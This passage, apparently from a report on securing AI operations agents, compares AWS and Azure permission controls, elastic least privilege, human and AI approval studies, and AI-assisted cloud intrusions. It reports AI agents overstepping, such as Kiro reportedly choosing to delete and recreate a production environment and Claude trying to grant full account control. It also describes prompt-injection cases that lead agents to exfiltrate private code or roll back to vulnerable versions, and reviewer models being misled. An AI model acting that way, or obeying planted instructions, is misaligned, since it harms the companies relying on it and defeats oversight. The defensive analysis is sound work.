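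| Change an identity policy | Doesn't allow it | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | Blocked |

Takayama tried the first two. The other results follow from the text of the policy and AWS's table of refusals.

In the second request, the caution prevented a useful repair. Takayama had deleted the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent found the cause and wrote a plan to restore the rule, but couldn't carry it out because AWS had left the necessary operation off the list. The same operation can also expose a database to the whole internet, which is a good reason to exclude it, though AWS's actual reason may have been different.

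For the fourth request, a customer might replace AWS's policy with a role that can edit identity policies. The fixed refusals Takayama lists cover permissions boundaries and handing over roles, but not every identity change, so the supported-actions list would have to block the rest.

#### Which layer covers the unknown

The ready-made policy is a denylist, so a service that AWS launches next year will be allowed under the ceiling unless AWS excludes it. The policy also doesn't block some permission changes in existing services. For example, a storage bucket can have its own access policy, which belongs to the storage service, not to any of the nine excluded families.

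The fixed refusals have the same weakness, because data can disappear without a request to delete it. If someone shortens a system's backup retention period, the system automatically deletes the older backups.

The supported-actions list is an allowlist, so it blocks any action that AWS hasn't added. AWS doesn't need to work out how a new service could be used for harm before the list blocks it, but the agent also can't use that service for legitimate repairs.

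Of these limits, customers set only the role. AWS controls the supported actions, the refusals and the software that writes each session policy. If that software had a flaw, customers would have only the role as a limit of their own, which is a good reason to replace the role's ready-made policy with a narrower one. An operation that the role doesn't permit fails even if an operator approves it.

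AWS guidance from December 2025, when the agent had read-only access, describes several ways to narrow a role's permissions. A policy can limit the agent to certain services, regions and resources, such as only functions whose names begin with `production-`. It can also select resources by tag, but then anyone who can edit tags can change which resources the agent can access.

The same guidance warns that an agent with too little access may miss the cause of a fault, because a slow application may depend on a network or database outside the boundary. Diagnosis can require broad access even when the repair is a single change. A company can therefore reasonably give the agent a broad role for reading and a narrow one for making changes, as long as it accounts for the risk of leaks from broad read access.

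A role also needs a trust policy, which lists who may take it on. AWS's agent works for many customers, and one customer might try to get the service to use another customer's role, which is known as the confused deputy problem. A template that AWS published on 14 October adds conditions to prevent this.

Companies that build their own agents have to set up more of this themselves. AWS explains that on AgentCore, an agent's main role applies to everything it does, and the platform's settings can't narrow that role for a single call. To get the effect of a session policy, the developer has to write the agent so that it requests narrower temporary credentials.

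The formula also applies only within AWS. On 20 November, AWS added guidance on expanded actions in GitHub, GitLab and three other outside services. IAM doesn't check what the agent does there, so the limits come from the permissions on each connection. A change the agent makes in GitHub might also start a release pipeline that would change AWS resources under its own role. Neither the agent's ceiling nor its session policy would apply to that role.

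### Azure's sandbox and the borrowed permission

Azure SRE Agent relies more on separating the agent's parts. The customer chooses which resource groups the agent's identity can reach. Each tool call starts a new process inside the virtual machine that runs the agent's commands. That process and anything it started end when the call does.

According to Microsoft, a tool receives only the environment variables explicitly declared for it, and one call can't read another call's variables. These limits address the leak of environment secrets in Goel's experiment.

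The separate service that holds the agent's credentials issues some tokens for a single use. Microsoft's description is inconsistent about whether the tool receives these tokens. In one passage, the service gives the token to the tool's process. In another, the outbound proxy attaches it to the outgoing request, and the tool's code never handles it. The second arrangement would be safer because malicious code in the tool couldn't copy the token.

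The proxy limits outgoing connections to known service domains. This blocks transfers to an attacker's own server, but it may not block transfers to the attacker's account on an approved service, as Mandiant's testers showed with GitHub.

None of these measures reduces what the agent can do with the permissions it has. The agent can also perform an operation that its own identity doesn't permit if the user approves a prompt to run it with the user's credentials. Microsoft says the agent doesn't keep those credentials afterwards.

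Approval therefore has opposite effects in the two products. AWS issues credentials that are narrower than the role, while Azure's fallback can extend the agent's access beyond its own identity's permissions to whatever the approving user is allowed to do. If a company gives the agent read-only access and a senior administrator uses it to investigate an outage, the agent can do almost anything the administrator can, as long as the administrator keeps clicking Approve.

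An advantage of the fallback is that the company needn't give the agent a permanent role that can make changes. But an auditor who checked only the agent's identity would underestimate how much damage the agent could do. Engineers could reduce the risk by using the agent from accounts without administrator rights.

### Turning a sentence into permissions

A fixed role has to cover every task the agent might do, so it is too broad for almost all of them. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub with an older kind of access token. The assistant gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and can use them in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools. Its next task might be to fix a failing build, and for that it has to write code.

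Phone apps avoid this problem because their developers know in advance what the apps will do, so they can list the permissions needed and the phone's owner can review them. An agent's user defines the job in a sentence, and the job can change as the agent learns more. "Find out why checkout is slow and fix it" might require restarting a payment service, adding servers or changing a database, and the user may not have decided which of these is acceptable.

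*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts a formal policy as a correct translation of a plain-language request if both allow the same actions in every situation the system could reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the request is ambiguous.

The researchers divide the difficulty into three open problems. The first is to define the terms that N leaves vague, such as which data counts as sensitive. The second is to compare N with P reliably, perhaps by restricting how people phrase their requests. The third is to build a program for writing P that comes with a limit on how far P can differ from N, and that can revise the policy as the task changes.

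The researchers prefer to have predictable software enforce a policy that somebody has verified. A language model could instead write a policy for each task or judge each action as it comes up, but they object that nobody could then prove which actions it would allow, and that an attacker could try to fool it like any other model.

AWS Greenlight, released in preview in December 2026, follows part of this plan. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes how it works. A language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards, runbooks and records of past tool calls. Greenlight then uses automated reasoning, which applies mathematical logic, to find conflicting rules and paths to resources that the agent shouldn't reach. Before approving a proposed rule, staff can see which recorded calls it would have blocked.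 The agent can't change the approved rules because they're enforced outside the agent.

Automated reasoning can reveal harms that developers didn't foresee because it checks every combination of actions within a model of the system, not just the situations they thought to test. When it finds a combination that breaks a rule, it returns the steps as a counterexample.

However, Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* reports that AWS accepts the proof covers only the policies and system the organisation has specified, and doesn't show that the organisation chose the right rules. Suppose the retailer proves that its agent can't delete a production database, but leaves a release tool whose scripts can erase tables out of the specification. The tables would still be at risk despite the valid proof.

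Permission rules based on an agent's past behaviour need particular care. If the agent has been using a shell when a file reader would be enough, the records make the shell look necessary.

Greenlight can deploy its rules to AgentCore's gateway, a checkpoint between agents and their tools. According to AWS, once a customer attaches a policy, the gateway blocks every tool call the policy doesn't permit. The gateway can check only the calls that pass through it, so a company also has to make sure the agent can't reach the same systems another way.

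### Permissions that run out

Parkinson and colleagues propose a different approach, elastic least privilege, which doesn't require anyone to predict the exact permissions a task needs. An agent starts with very few permissions and borrows more, at a price, as it works. The idea builds on older schemes for people. In 2004, for example, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, suggested giving intelligence staff tokens to spend on risky access to documents.

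The agent's owner sets a baseline of permissions that the agent always holds, and an envelope, which is the most it can borrow without a change of policy. The company's security staff set a ceiling, which forbids certain operations and combinations. One forbidden combination comes from Meta's Agents Rule of Two, under which an agent may not have all three of these in one session: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something.

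Borrowed permissions expire. In the example settings, an agent can hold permission to read for up to 60 minutes and permission to write for up to 20. While it holds them, it pays

cost per minute = s × Σ (h × w)

The weight w depends on the power of each permission and might be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and grows when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier s is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. With one of the three properties in Meta's rule, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. Adding the third would make s infinite, so no budget would be large enough to allow it.

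The agent borrows permissions and pays for them from a budget that refills over time. When the budget reaches zero, the service that issues credentials revokes every permission the agent has borrowed. The agent can see the price of each option and return permissions early to save money.

Parkinson and colleagues have not tested this on a real agent. They illustrate it with a short simulation in which a budget of 600 units refills at 5 units a minute. They chose these settings to make the behaviour easy to see.

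In one simulated task, an agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Because it has already read public comments, which count as untrusted input, read access to the code uses 1.5 units a minute, and read and write access together use 12. The agent starts with read access, borrows write access six minutes later, and returns both after another six minutes, using 93 units in total. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

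In the other task, which is an attack, a public issue contains a hidden instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to one private repository a minute, and the rate at which it uses up its budget climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. After eight repositories, its budget can't cover a ninth. The owner then receives a single request, which grows to cover 22 private repositories, although the task was to summarise some issues. About 18 minutes after the first loan, the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight.

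The agent tries twice to open a pull request that would publish the code, and the ceiling blocks both attempts. By the second attempt, the agent has lost access to the private repositories, but the rule still applies because the agent read them earlier in the session.

The ceiling prevented the theft in this simulation, and the budget offered much less protection. The budget guarantees that, over any period, an agent's weighted time holding borrowed permissions can't exceed its starting budget plus any refills and extra credit from the owner. Over an hour that begins with a full budget, this comes to 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units, enough to keep read access to 15 repositories for the whole hour at the lowest possible rate of one unit per minute each. An agent can copy a repository in far less than an hour. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee limits exposure rather than harm,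 and advise putting irreversible actions under the ceiling or requiring approval for each use.

Even this guarantee holds only if all of the agent's access goes through the service that issues credentials. The budget would not cover a forgotten cloud key on a developer's laptop. Attackers could also use up the budget on purpose, which could leave an operations agent without the permissions it needs during an outage.

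It is unknown whether agents would respond to prices. They might ignore them, or use so few permissions that they fail to finish the task. Parkinson and colleagues suggest comparing agents that get no information, a plain instruction to use few permissions, visible prices, or visible prices with an enforced budget. There is room for improvement. In a test they cite, covering 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with excessive permissions more than 30% of the time, even though a tool with fewer permissions would have been enough.

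### Following the data

Ordinary permissions determine whether an agent can read something, but not what it does with the contents. The retailer's agent might, with good reason, be allowed to read customer orders to diagnose a fault and to post on a software supplier's support forum. If it copies an order into a forum post, it leaks the customer's address without exceeding either permission.

Information-flow control deals with this by attaching labels to data and tracking them. The orders would carry a label such as "customer data", anything made from them would inherit it, and a rule would stop the agent from posting labelled text to the forum. The rule applies whatever the reason for the post, so it works against a planted instruction, a careless summary or a cause nobody has thought of. Information-flow control might have helped in all eleven attacks in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*,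 since each involved an improper flow of information.

Language models make the tracking difficult. When a conventional program copies a name from one field to another, a tracker can follow it. A language model mixes everything it has read, so the only safe assumption at present is that each output carries the labels of all the inputs. Once the retailer's agent has read an order, even its sentence "the disk is full" counts as customer data. After an hour's work, everything the agent writes may carry every label, so the labels no longer separate customer data from anything else. Security researchers call this label explosion.

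One proposed remedy is to estimate how much each input influenced the output, for instance by removing it and seeing whether the agent acts differently. Another is to trace the influence inside the model. Neither yet provides the firm guarantee that makes information-flow control attractive in ordinary software.

The practical alternative is to allow exceptions. Declassification lets specified sensitive information out, perhaps after a program removes names and addresses. Endorsement lets the agent treat some untrusted data as trusted for a limited purpose, such as following a supplier's signed instructions for using its software. A signature shows where the instructions came from but doesn't make them safe, so someone still has to decide when an exception is justified.

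Parkinson and colleagues use a cruder version that marks the whole session with each kind of data it has touched. This version is much easier to build, but it would suit infrastructure agents poorly if a company applied Meta's rule literally. An operations agent reads logs that contain strangers' words and often customers' details, and its job is to change something in response, so it has all three forbidden properties almost as soon as it starts work. Parkinson and colleagues would require either the owner to approve an exception for each use or a trusted step to clean the data and pass it to a separate session. AIOpsShield, which replaces visitors' text in logs with labels, could do part of that cleaning.

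### When the task needs the dangerous permission

Even the narrowest permissions can't prevent an agent from doing harm with the ones its task requires. AWS advertises that its agent may recommend undoing a recent code change to end an outage. An agent that carries out such repairs needs permission to restore earlier versions of software, and it can use that permission to restore a version with a known security hole. Pasquini and colleagues tricked agents into proposing a return to such a version.

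A session policy could limit the agent to the right operation on the right application and still let it roll back to a vulnerable version. A company could add a rule that the agent may roll back only to versions that pass a security scan. That would be worthwhile, but it is another control for a known danger, because someone has to think of old vulnerabilities before writing the rule.

Limits on how much an agent can change at a time require less foresight. A company might let the agent restart one server at a time, or change one region per hour. These limits would contain a bad restart whatever caused it, but they would also slow down good repairs, and most would still allow a single wrong change to the company's main database.

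The same is true of the route in Takayama's test. A route that reconnects an application and one that diverts its traffic to a stranger require the same permission on the same network and differ only in their destination. AWS shows the operator the exact operation before it runs, which helps if the operator knows what the destination should be.

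## When does human approval help?

A role's permissions determine whether an agent may delete databases, while an approval step lets a person decide whether a particular deletion serves the current task. In the retailer's example, the permission check couldn't distinguish between four requests to delete `orders-archive`. An engineer who sees the request before it runs knows whether they asked for the deletion, so they could stop one that came from a planted instruction or the model's mistake.

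Approval would help less in the other two cases. A spiteful engineer would approve their own request, so someone else would have to review it to stop them. A thief who sends the request directly with a stolen token would never trigger the agent's approval prompt.

A person can also notice that an action makes no sense even if no rule forbids it, so approval is one of the few controls that might catch a harm nobody anticipated. This works only if the agent has to wait for an answer and the person thinks carefully about the request.

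### Review and autonomous modes in Azure

Azure SRE Agent has two run modes. In review mode, the agent proposes an operation and waits for someone to click Approve or Deny. Only people with the SRE Agent Administrator role can approve. In autonomous mode, the agent acts and then reports what it did. Microsoft recommends review mode for production incidents and security alerts, and autonomous mode for incidents in staging or development, daily health checks and cost reports.

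A new agent's general setting defaults to review, but it applies only where there is no more specific setting. Incident response plans and scheduled tasks, which start the agent automatically, have their own setting, which defaults to autonomous. Customers who want to approve production changes should therefore check every plan.

Review mode also covers only operations on Azure infrastructure. Unless the customer adds separate controls, the agent can send emails, post to Teams and query outside data sources without approval, so a planted instruction to email someone a password might never trigger an approval request.

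In the memory-alarm example from Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, the approval request includes the agent's evidence for a restart. This helps an engineer who has just woken up, but the agent chose that evidence. If an attacker had planted a false diagnosis in a log and the agent had accepted it, the engineer would be reading the attacker's explanation.

Microsoft suggests starting in review mode for two to four weeks, then automating the kinds of action that staff consistently approve. This is sensible if staff considered each request. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. If engineers approve everything without reading it, every kind of action they approved will appear safe to automate.

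### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, AWS customers in part of mainland China lost access to Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending. The Financial Times and Amazon have given different explanations.

The newspaper's February 2026 account relied on four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, they said engineers had let AWS's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Employees also described a second outage, involving Amazon Q Developer. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

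Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It calls the interruption brief, says it affected one service in one of 39 regions worldwide, and reports no customer inquiries about it. It also calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon's explanation that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

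These accounts differ more on the cause than on the events. In its statement, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro chose to delete the environment. Both accounts describe permissions that were too broad, and Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for production access. Amazon is right that a person or a script could have done the same damage with that role. But if the newspaper's sources are right, the role led to damage that day because an agent chose a drastic repair and nobody had to approve it first. Without Amazon's internal review of the outage, outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed.

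The case shows how an approval rule can fail, whoever was to blame. Suppose a company requires two people to approve any production change but enforces the rule only in its release pipeline. A senior operator also has an emergency role that can change production directly, and knows to use it sparingly. An agent working under the operator's login gets the same role, and the control plane accepts the agent's requests without checking whether a second person has approved them.

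Kiro's own approval prompts are a weaker safeguard than the two-person rule because the user configures which actions Kiro can take and may be the only person who sees the request. A company can fix this by giving the agent permission only after approval. For example, AWS's hosted agent receives credentials for a change only after an operator approves it.

### How carefully people approve

People approve nearly all agent requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Researchers can learn more by including a request that people should refuse and checking whether they do.

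Anthropic studied human approval with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than an engineer responsible for a live database. Anthropic was also comparing them with a product it wanted to make the default. Still, the decline fits older research on security warnings, which found that people pay less attention to a warning each time they see it.

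People did much better in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through 18 everyday actions described in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these actions.

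For a second group, a model allowed eight routine actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked only 53.9% of those seven. Fewer prompts didn't make people more selective, although 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone. Some approvals were understandable. For example, most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to.

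A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and they blocked only about 40% of excessive actions. Yan did not randomly assign everyone in this group, so the comparison is less certain. But a person had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran in this group.

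Developers' reports suggest similar habits. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully may be less careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code, so reviewing the code won't catch it. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions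 without close review, perhaps because heavy users of agents hear about more incidents and face more approval requests.

### AI models as reviewers

AI companies have responded by letting a second model answer many of the approval prompts. Claude Code's auto mode sends riskier actions to a reviewer model that sees the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for approval. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. Later versions start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

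OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar option, in which an automatic reviewer examines only requests to act outside the agent's sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often with this option than in manual mode.

The developers ran most of the published tests themselves. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) is an exception. Ji, Li and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 operations tasks with deliberately vague instructions, such as to clean up old files or restart an unhealthy service, and judged each of the 253 changes the agent attempted.

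| Reviewer and test | Dangerous actions stopped | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers, one dangerous command each | 13.6% | – |
| Claude Code's reviewer, same commands | 89% | – |
| Claude Code's reviewer, real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | 83% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Claude Code's auto mode, vague operations tasks (Ji and colleagues) | 19% | 20% |
| Codex's reviewer, invented dangerous actions and real requests that users had approved | 90.3% | 0.9% |

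The differences depend heavily on the test. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets close together, for instance by giving similar names to different people's jobs. Auto mode didn't send every change to its reviewer, and the reviewer missed 70.3% of the unsafe changes it did examine. On the service-restart tasks, auto mode blocked 13 of 40 safe changes and allowed three of four unsafe ones. These results matter for infrastructure agents because operations requests are often as vague as the ones in the test.

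Anthropic's 83% catch rate comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Users have an advantage in judging consent because they know what they meant, provided they read the approval request.

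Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer, whose miss rate on invented attacks fell from 12% to 7% after a round of testing with the safety company Apollo Research. In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Willison (2026) asks for more independent confirmation. The attacks in that test were tuned against an older Claude model, and defences often do worse once attackers adapt to them.

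AI reviewers have caught serious mistakes. When an Anthropic employee asked for read-only access to billing, Claude tried to grant a role with full control of the cloud account, and auto mode's reviewer stopped it. But Trębacz and colleagues say testers misled Codex's reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect such systems to offer guarantees. A model that hides its intentions could also make a harmful request look ordinary.

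An inattentive person adds almost nothing to a good AI reviewer. In Anthropic's study, the model stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six that it had allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943, an improvement of less than one percentage point, and 110 would still have passed.

Anthropic nevertheless advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its study doesn't contradict this advice, because the testers were clicking through a stream of routine prompts. An engineer who examines one proposed database change may do far better, but the study didn't measure that.

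### Seeing the consequences before approving

People also approve harmful actions because the prompt doesn't show them the harm. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). In 31 of them, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

A reviewer may need to see the steps that led to a command as well as the command itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only that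 request has little reason to refuse.

Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
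| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect summarised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from the summary could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from about 20 percentage points better to 4 points worse. Half the requests were harmful, far more than in ordinary work, which probably kept people alert. Even with the best version, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

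Software can also find out what a command does by running it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper that runs each command in a sandbox with no network access and records the effects. An AI reviewer then decides whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state. On one benchmark, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 14.8% with six existing systems. When the researchers hid the harm inside a tool that the command called, the figures were 7.8% and at least 35.3%.

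Caper can restore files inside its sandbox, but it couldn't test deleting a live cloud database this way, because the control plane would carry out the request.

Engineers can preview cloud changes with Terraform, a widely used tool that works from text files describing the infrastructure they want. The command `terraform plan` compares those files with what exists and lists each resource that Terraform would create, change, replace or delete, and `terraform apply` makes the changes. If engineers save a plan and apply the saved copy, Terraform attempts only the changes in it, and rejects it if Terraform's record of the infrastructure has changed since.

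Suppose an engineer asks the retailer's agent to encrypt an existing database in Amazon RDS, AWS's relational database service. The agent changes one line, which looks like an obvious security improvement. But RDS can't encrypt an existing database in place, so Terraform would delete it and create a new one. Terraform's plan marks the database for replacement, so an attentive reviewer could stop the change before any data is lost. If Kiro's repair had gone through a similar preview, a second engineer could have seen the deletion before it happened.

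A plan also lets the reviewer make one decision about the whole change. With separate prompts, an engineer might approve eleven harmless steps before seeing the deletion in the twelfth, and stopping then could leave the system half changed. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. These are written plans for how Claude will do a task, not Terraform's lists of resources. The higher rejection rate suggests that people engage more with plans, but not necessarily that they catch more dangers, since users may reject many plans because they prefer another approach.

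A Terraform plan covers only the resources Terraform manages. It doesn't show how many customers depend on a server or what a script will do when it runs. A reviewer can also overlook one deletion in a list of 300 changes, so software should flag deletions and replacements before the reviewer starts reading.

Separating planning from applying protects the company only if the agent can't apply changes alone. The company can give the agent only enough access to produce a plan and let a pipeline apply the approved copy under the pipeline's own role. An agent that holds the pipeline's credentials could skip the review.

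### Which actions merit a person's attention

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system in which fixed rules block the most dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person reviews everything else. How an action is handled depends on whether anyone can undo it and how much damage it would do if it were wrong.

A person should review any attempt by an infrastructure agent to delete data or backups, unless the rules already forbid it. A person should also review changes to access rights, network exposure or security logging, and changes that affect many production systems at once. Reading a performance chart or restarting a single test server rarely justifies interrupting someone. Actions that nobody has classified should go to a person by default, since a list of known dangers wouldn't include them.

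Asking a person to approve every action would use up the attention these cases need. Anthropic says permission prompts can require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. People took 33 seconds with Hossain and colleagues' best prompt, and at that rate 200 requests would take almost two hours.

Many developers avoid that work by turning the prompts off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with `python`, which can run almost anything. Too many prompts about harmless actions can lead users to turn off the prompts that would have appeared before dangerous ones.

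AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* recommends human approval after automated security scans, so the reviewer can concentrate on whether the change is right, and again before release to production. It treats the reviewer as a secondary control, because people miss things too. For the most serious changes, the reviewer should be someone other than the person who gave the agent the task.

Yan's results suggest that reducing the number of prompts may not be enough. A company could test its own reviewers as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing them a dangerous request that can't run. If they approve most of these, the company shouldn't count on approval to stop a real one.

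## If prevention fails, can the harm be noticed and undone in time?

When a reviewer approves a harmful request, or nobody reviews it, the company can still limit the damage if someone notices what is happening, decides that it is harmful and cuts off access before the damage becomes permanent. Published accounts of intrusions show how long these steps can take and how much time defenders have had.

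### How much time defenders have

On 28 November 2025, an intruder gained administrator rights in a company's AWS account about eight minutes after stealing a key. The company had left the key in a publicly readable storage bucket. The key gave permission to edit a small program that ran with administrator rights, and the intruder used that program to obtain an administrator's credentials. Brucato and Clark (2026), of the security firm Sysdig, reconstruct the attack from CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests, in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*.

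| Time since the theft | What the intruder did |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | Tried and failed to take on roles named `admin` and `Administrator`, then got into three others |
| 8 minutes | Obtained keys for an administrator |
| 11 minutes | Created a new administrator |
| 58 minutes | Began using AI models at the company's expense |
| 65–95 minutes | Searched stored secrets, files and databases |
| 102 minutes | Rented a machine costing $32.77 an hour, then shut it down after five minutes |
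| 111 minutes | Lost access |

The company had more than eight minutes to limit the damage. The intruder first used the AI models fifty minutes after stealing the administrator keys, and the long search for secrets came later. A responder who cut off access during those fifty minutes would have prevented most of the recorded harm. But an intruder who wanted to destroy the account could have started deleting its contents as soon as they had the keys.

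The evidence that AI helped is circumstantial. The intruder's code had comments and thorough error handling, although the intruder had only minutes to write it. One script tried to download files from an Anthropic code repository that doesn't exist. Brucato and Clark say the code "strongly suggests" that a language model wrote it, and the invented repository is hard to explain any other way. The intruder also tried account numbers that didn't belong to the victim, which Brucato and Clark treat as further potential evidence. One of these, 123456789012, is weaker evidence because AWS uses it as an example in its documentation. None of this shows how much time AI saved, since the method was already well known and a skilled attacker might have had scripts ready.

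The security firm Sygnia investigated a slower attack, in which a lone extortionist took about 72 hours to gain broad control of a company's AWS systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*, the attacker got in through a weakness in an internet-facing application, then simultaneously searched for credentials, created backdoors, copied databases and disrupted services to show the victim what else could happen. The disruption included blocking access to storage, shutting down containers and emptying message queues. Gaps in the company's monitoring helped the attacker.

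Sygnia believes the attack would have taken weeks without AI. Express Computer's *AI supercharges cloud attacks* lists its reasons, including several credentials used almost simultaneously from one source, scripts written on the spot for this environment, and neatly structured files. These are good signs of automation, and the tailored scripts point to a language model. But Sygnia is inferring AI use from what the attacker left behind, and "weeks" is an estimate. It's also unclear whether anyone paid. OODA Loop's *Lone Attacker Uses AI to Breach AWS Cloud Environment in 72 Hours* says the attacker successfully extorted the victim, while ThaiCERT's *Lone Hacker Uses AI to Successfully Breach AWS Cloud Environment* (2026) mentions only an attempt.

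Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives more direct evidence of AI use. The attacker in a ransomware case told Unit 42 during negotiations that they had used frontier AI models and specialised agent software. Extortionists have a reason to exaggerate their abilities, but this evidence at least doesn't depend on inferring AI use from the style of the code.

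The timing of requests can also suggest that an intruder is an AI agent. In December 2026 AWS described an intruder that took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes on one of its decoy servers. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) reports that about a quarter of the actions came less than half a second after the previous one, and that the longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the intruder changed strategy. AWS reasoned that a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools on the server. A fixed script could have kept up the pace but couldn't have used tools it wasn't written for. AWS concluded with "moderate confidence" that the intruder was an autonomous agent.

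Even a very fast attacker may stay for a long time. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes an AI-run intrusion that lasted 16 days and included a burst of 56 requests in 141 milliseconds. No human could have reacted during that burst, but defenders had many other chances to notice the intrusion.

### Noticing harm that no rule describes

A monitoring system can look for departures from normal behaviour, an approach called anomaly detection. Brucato and Clark recommend watching for calls to AI models that nobody in the account normally uses, and for one user listing resources across many regions. Defenders can recognise such activity as unusual without knowing what an intruder is planning.

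Normal behaviour is harder to define for an infrastructure agent than for an ordinary program. An ordinary program sends similar requests every day, while an agent investigating a strange outage may have good reason to read logs it has never opened before. A company could compare the agent with its own past behaviour on similar tasks, such as restarting web servers, but that works poorly for rare emergencies. If somebody was already misusing the agent when the company recorded its normal behaviour, the misuse will look normal.

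Another approach is to combine signals that mean little separately. Sysdig's product has rules for single events, such as the creation of an administrator, and for sequences, such as moving through several roles to gain more power. Darktrace, another security vendor, describes an intrusion in which the sequence of events revealed the attacker, though no single event was decisive. Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents in July 2026 by connecting separate signals, while OpenAI's own alert came from unusual use of credentials.

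Attackers try to break these connections. The intruder in the Sysdig case changed IP addresses with every request and spread the work over 19 identities (five users and 14 sessions under various roles). A system that examined each address or identity separately would have detected little activity from any of them. To reconstruct the attack, it would have to track which identity created or assumed each of the others.

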